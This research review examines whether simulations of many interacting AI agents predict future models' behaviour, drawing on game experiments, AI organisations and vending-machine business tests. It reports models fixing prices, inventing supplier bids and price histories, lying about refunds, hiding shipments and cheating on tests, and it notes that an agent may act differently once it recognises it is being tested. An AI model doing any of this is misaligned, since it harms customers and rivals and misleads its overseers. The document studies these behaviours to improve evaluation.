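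This work matters only if there are many powerful AI systems rather than a single dominant one, individual agents are reasonably well aligned, and intelligent agents do not solve their coordination problems unaided. Soto put the probability of the last condition at 65 per cent.

Soto also concedes several obstacles:

- Results from short, simple experiments may not transfer to a long and complicated future, and some assumptions about transfer may be impossible to test.
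- Computing power is limited, so researchers can try only a few of the possible starting conditions.
- Realistic experiments may require internet access, which could be dangerous with advanced agents.
- The experiments produce more material than people can evaluate, so other AI systems have to help.
- The results may only shift probabilities slightly, without revealing dangers that nobody had considered.
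- The whole system may be too chaotic for experiments to say anything useful.

Some of these obstacles have shrunk since 2024. Small games are now cheap to repeat, and Emergence AI has run several towns for about two weeks each. The danger of realistic experiments is more concrete now that OpenAI's agents have attacked an outside company during a security test. Language models now do most of the labelling, but often nobody has measured their accuracy.

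Transfer from simulations to the outside world remains the main problem. Soto partly answers it by arguing that AI agents are so fast that they will interact mostly with one another, so a simulation needs to include less of the outside world. This may become true, but many of the failures seen outside simulations so far involved people, such as strangers who gave an agent orders or charities that received invented claims. Kozobarich cites more recent work on "open-world evaluations", which recommends long studies in rich environments to understand how agents will function in real workplaces.

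### The case against simulated dilemmas

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma are unlikely to help, because cooperation in a game is a poor reason to expect cooperation elsewhere. Researchers like such games because the outcomes are easy to classify as cooperative or uncooperative.

Part of the problem is that the games are too simple. But in more complicated games, it becomes hard to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general reasoning ability. For example, agents may empty the shared lake because they are selfish or because they have miscalculated how much they can safely catch.

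Current models also react strongly to framing. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents went from nearly always cooperating to mostly defecting when only the layout of the prompt changed, so a cooperation rate measured with a single prompt is an unreliable basis for a forecast. Models may also have read about famous games, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it otherwise would.

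Tilli's most important objection for predicting the behaviour of future models is that an agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate only because it has not worked out that defecting pays. Researchers might mistake this for good character, and the cooperation could disappear in a more capable model. The low contributions of o1 in the public goods game fit this worry. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed almost as often when it reasoned at length as when it did not, so cooperation is not always a sign of poor strategy.

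### Measuring properties instead

Tilli proposes breaking cooperation down into properties of the individual agent. Researchers would study how each property affects what happens in a group, and separately measure to what extent a given model has it. The proposal lists 27 properties in five clusters, based on a workshop at a 2025 retreat.

| Cluster | Example | Question to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Positional preferences | Does the agent want to end up better off than others? |
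| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind | Can it predict how other agents will respond? |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | Does it keep a commitment that has become costly? |
| Norms | Third-party sanctioning | Does it penalise agents that break established norms? |
| Strategy | Exploitability | How easily can others take advantage of it? |

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model would preserve the shared lake. They could test its arithmetic about renewable resources in dozens of unrelated settings, and test whether it keeps promises when it would gain by breaking them. They would use these scores to predict how long the lake will last, and then run the simulation. If agents with high scores on both tests still emptied the lake, the researchers would know that they had missed a property that matters.

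Simulations then test predictions made from a model's properties, rather than serving as an exam the model passes or fails. Using many different tasks for one property also reduces the effect of any single wording, and at least some of the tasks should be harder to recognise as tests.

Tilli distinguishes what an agent can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A model may be very good at deception but rarely deceive anyone. The propensities of current models come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so Tilli doubts that these propensities reveal much about future agents trained for other purposes. This limits the property approach and simulations equally.

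The approach also depends on listing the right properties, and Tilli acknowledges that an overlooked or badly defined one might make earlier analysis obsolete. One of the proposal's examples, the "What if everybody did that?" experiment, is less clear than it looks because the added sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit.

A later version of the argument, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents.

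### When a group behaves worse than its members

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether good behaviour in one agent carries over to a team. They built a consultancy of agents with different jobs that emailed one another, and a software team with a project manager and several programmers. They also gave the same tasks to single agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.1.

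The consultancy had to write business plans for ten of the twelve tasks, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against companies. For the other two, the software team had to build a news recommendation system and a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. For example, misinformation in the news data tended to attract more views. For the consultancy, "ethics" meant following the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. In the software tasks, it meant recommending less misinformation or missing fewer cases of sepsis.

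In one task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of the work, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The organisation proposed to find customers in low-income postcodes and keep offering them automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

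Refusals explain only about a fifth of this gap. They contribute to it because an agent that refuses gets a perfect ethics score. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics with refusals included, and 2.27 points higher (1.59 standard deviations) with all refusals removed.

Human annotators also scored the organisations lower than the single agents, but by a smaller margin than the language model that did the main scoring. The annotators rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin and gave the organisations an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The model's averages were 0.42 and 0.85. The gap was 0.87 standard deviations for the annotators and 1.74 for the model, so the effect seems real but is probably smaller than the model's scores suggest.

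The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into small parts, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Agents that did object often had no influence. Other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, agents that reviewed one another's work mostly ran the existing tests and approved it.

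The researchers also varied the organisation, sampling 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents. Structure made little difference to the gap, but the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

#### Did the gap persist in a newer model?

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and compared the models with a regression:

score = baseline + β₁M + β₂N + β₃MN

M is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and N is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between organisation and single agent is β₁ for Opus 4.1 and β₁ + β₃ for Opus 4.5. The coefficient β₂ is the change in single agents from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5.

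| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) | Change in single agents (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.066 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.024 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.213 |

The gap between single agents and organisations nearly vanished in two settings and stayed the same in the third, where both improved equally. A prediction that the gap would carry over from one model to the next would have been correct in one of the three settings.

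Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the GPT models mostly showed none. This is only weak evidence that GPT teams are safer, because GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often could not send emails in the right format.

These results support Soto's view that knowing the individual agents is not enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise argues about real incidents that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have. But Tilli's approach might have predicted part of the problem. Researchers could give one agent only the financial projections for a predatory loan and see whether it objects. They would still need a group to find out whether other agents would listen to the objection.

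### The same world with newer models

The best way to test predictions about future models is to keep a simulated world fixed and change only the model. Andon Labs' vending machine business comes close, because the company has tested one model after another in it.

| Claude model | Price-fixing | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Yes | Yes, including lies about refunds |
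| Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | None found |
| Fable 5 | Yes, and it started every cartel in five games | Yes, including an invented offer from a competing supplier |
| Opus 5 | Not stated, but it broke truces | Yes, including invented supplier bids |
| Opus 5.5 | None | Yes, including fake price histories |

The entry for Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), and the others come from Andon Labs. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to collude on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Across these releases, deception appeared, disappeared and came back. Anyone extending the trend after Opus 4.8 would have expected Fable 5 to write honest emails to suppliers, and would have been wrong within two weeks.

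Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. That gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that the share of its emails that coordinated prices was also more than twice as high. Fable 5 still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so, and a single honesty score would not show that limit to its misconduct.

The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). None of the three models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

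The three new models formed no cartels, but they competed in only four games. In other business simulations, Opus 4.8 formed cartels in a third of runs and Fable 5 in three-quarters. At Opus 4.8's rate, four independent games would all lack a cartel about 20 per cent of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. At Fable 5's rate, this would happen only 0.4 per cent of the time. The new models therefore probably collude less than Fable 5, but not necessarily less than Opus 4.8. They also faced different rivals, whose willingness to collude affects whether a cartel forms.

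Opus 4.8 also illustrates Tilli's point about weak goal pursuit. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. An agent that bargains so badly may not think of making up a rival's offer. But good conduct doesn't require poor performance. In the five games against Fable 5, GPT-5.5 accepted no invitation to collude and still finished ahead, although it had joined price cartels in earlier tests.

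#### Cooperation across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models scored similarly on coordination, between 0.62 and 0.85, but varied widely in how often they cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model line | Cooperation, from older to newer models |
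|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Anthropic's four larger models | All between 69.0% and 71.5% |

A simple forecast is that each new model will cooperate as often as the one before it. This forecast misses by 12, 32, 20 and 28 percentage points for the four changes in the OpenAI and Google lines, an average of 23, but it would have worked well for Anthropic's larger models. The trends in the table are also unreliable, because the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

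Defection rose from 49.7 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso warns that someone who made this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times more often, but the factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

Average rates can also hide a more important difference. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. An observer who saw only the first nine rounds would have had little reason to expect the two models to differ so much in the last.

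#### Evolution among newer models

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated an earlier study of ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with four newer models. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma on request, rather than playing it move by move. Programs then played these strategies against one another.

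The strategies competed in populations of twelve agents under a Moran process. At each step, the process copies one agent, with higher scorers more likely to be chosen, and replaces another agent with the copy. This continues until every agent has the same attitude. If scores made no difference, each attitude's chance of winning would equal its share of the starting population.

When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression won at most 27 per cent of runs for every combination of model and prompt, below the 33 per cent expected by chance. The older models showed the same pattern. But when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, aggression won 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance, so cooperation had largely lost its advantage. This also happened with the older models, and it is one of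 the few conditions that seem to have affected both generations in much the same way.

The study cannot show which attitude a model would choose for itself, because the researchers requested all three. Its results also conflict with those of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and colleagues, 2026), which simulated populations of hundreds of agents that copied successful peers. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that newer models made outcomes worse in those simulations. Willis and colleagues conclude that copying the most successful behaviour tends to lead large groups to poor outcomes. Group size, the method of copying or both could explain the conflict, and nobody has yet separated their effects.

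The comparisons suggest that skills such as coordination change more predictably between models than the tendency to cooperate or deceive does. A likely reason is that developers all want capable models but train the models' characters differently.

### What existing tests leave out

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail.

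| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | AI Village agents all searched for a contact list that one of them had invented |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Fishing agents emptied a shared lake |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people do not want them to | Vending machine agents fixed prices |

Researchers have studied some of these failures more than others. A survey that screened 500 search results and followed up references and recommendations found 32 papers on multi-agent evaluations. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination, about half covered conflict and only 5 measured collusion, with some papers counted in more than one category.

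All five collusion papers used party games such as Avalon and Werewolf, in which players are supposed to deceive one another. These games can show whether an agent is able to collude, but they are a poor guide to whether it would do so at work. Few of the 32 papers addressed specific dangers, with three on persuasion, one on autonomy and one on AI research. The survey may have missed papers, and more realistic tests of price-fixing now exist, but any absence of collusion in the older literature is mostly due to a lack of testing.

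The AI organisations do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. Their agents shared a goal and achieved it, so the failure was neither miscoordination nor conflict. They also did not secretly work together when they were supposed to compete. The closest match is emergent agency, one of seven risk factors listed by Hammond and colleagues, in which harmless parts combine into a system with different goals or abilities. A catalogue organised only by the three failures could therefore leave out one of the better-documented effects.

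### Does an AI society exist yet?

Predictions about whole societies of agents raise the question of whether anyone has observed one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has, and requires a society to have four properties.

| Property | What it requires | A system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the group's | A planner, a programmer and a reviewer that build one program together |
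| Rules and governance | Shared rules settle what agents may do and what follows if they break them | Agents that meet by chance on the open internet |
| Autonomy | The agents themselves make most of the decisions | Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies |
| Scale and complexity | A large population has lasting interactions that change over time | Two or three agents that haggle over a price |

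By these criteria, Smallville was too small and its agents shared cooperative goals. AgentSociety, a simulation with 10,000 agents, was large enough, but its agents also had cooperative goals and its designers fixed the rules. The naming game was too simple, and its agents had no individual objectives. Moltbook is large enough, but outsiders cannot tell how many of its posts reflect the agents' own decisions.

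Predicting a future society from these systems therefore means extrapolating across several changes at once. The models will be more capable, and the agents may also have rival goals, face different rules and interact with far more other agents. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues want researchers to make each property adjustable, such as the range of actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it.

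Their claim that no such society exists is hard to test, because they do not specify how many agents make a large population or how much steering by users is too much. Useful predictions may not require a full society. Shen and colleagues' software team would fail the first criterion, since its members served a common goal, but it resembles the way many companies already use agents.

### Three kinds of prediction

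Predictions about whether a behaviour is possible, under what conditions it occurs, and how often it will occur each need different evidence.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible, and simulations are good at producing such cases. A simulation in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence that a behaviour is impossible, especially for a more capable model. Some warnings have come true. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has, and the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that later incidents bore this out. This success is less impressive than a narrow forecast would have been, because the 2025 report covers dozens of possible problems.

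Predicting the conditions under which a behaviour will appear requires experiments that change one thing at a time. Vaid's experiments did this for cheating, which spread when agents saw that a cheat had been accepted. But the same condition can have little or no effect on a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test even after seeing an accepted cheat. Working in an organisation barely affected Opus 4.5's ethics in two of three settings.

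A rule that makes people cooperate more can make agents cooperate less. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that eight of eleven models began a public goods game with contributions close to those of people. Letting players pay to punish others raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. Agents that match people at the start of a game may therefore not respond to a new rule as people do.

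Researchers can rarely predict from this evidence how often a behaviour will occur. For a useful estimate, they would need many independent runs, settings that resemble real use and a new model that behaves like its predecessor. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so their results do not indicate what share of real organisations would behave badly. Even within one fixed game, forecasts based on the previous model were off by 23 percentage points on average.

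Researchers could test how well these observations predict the behaviour of more capable agents by writing down forecasts before a new model enters the same world. Zúñiga Bolívar came close to this by stating four hypotheses before the analysis. The results supported the predictions that cooperation would persist and that models from different companies would differ. They only partly supported the prediction that aggressive strategies would improve, and left open whether newer models cope better with random mistakes. All four hypotheses were about a direction or a difference, and none gave a rate.
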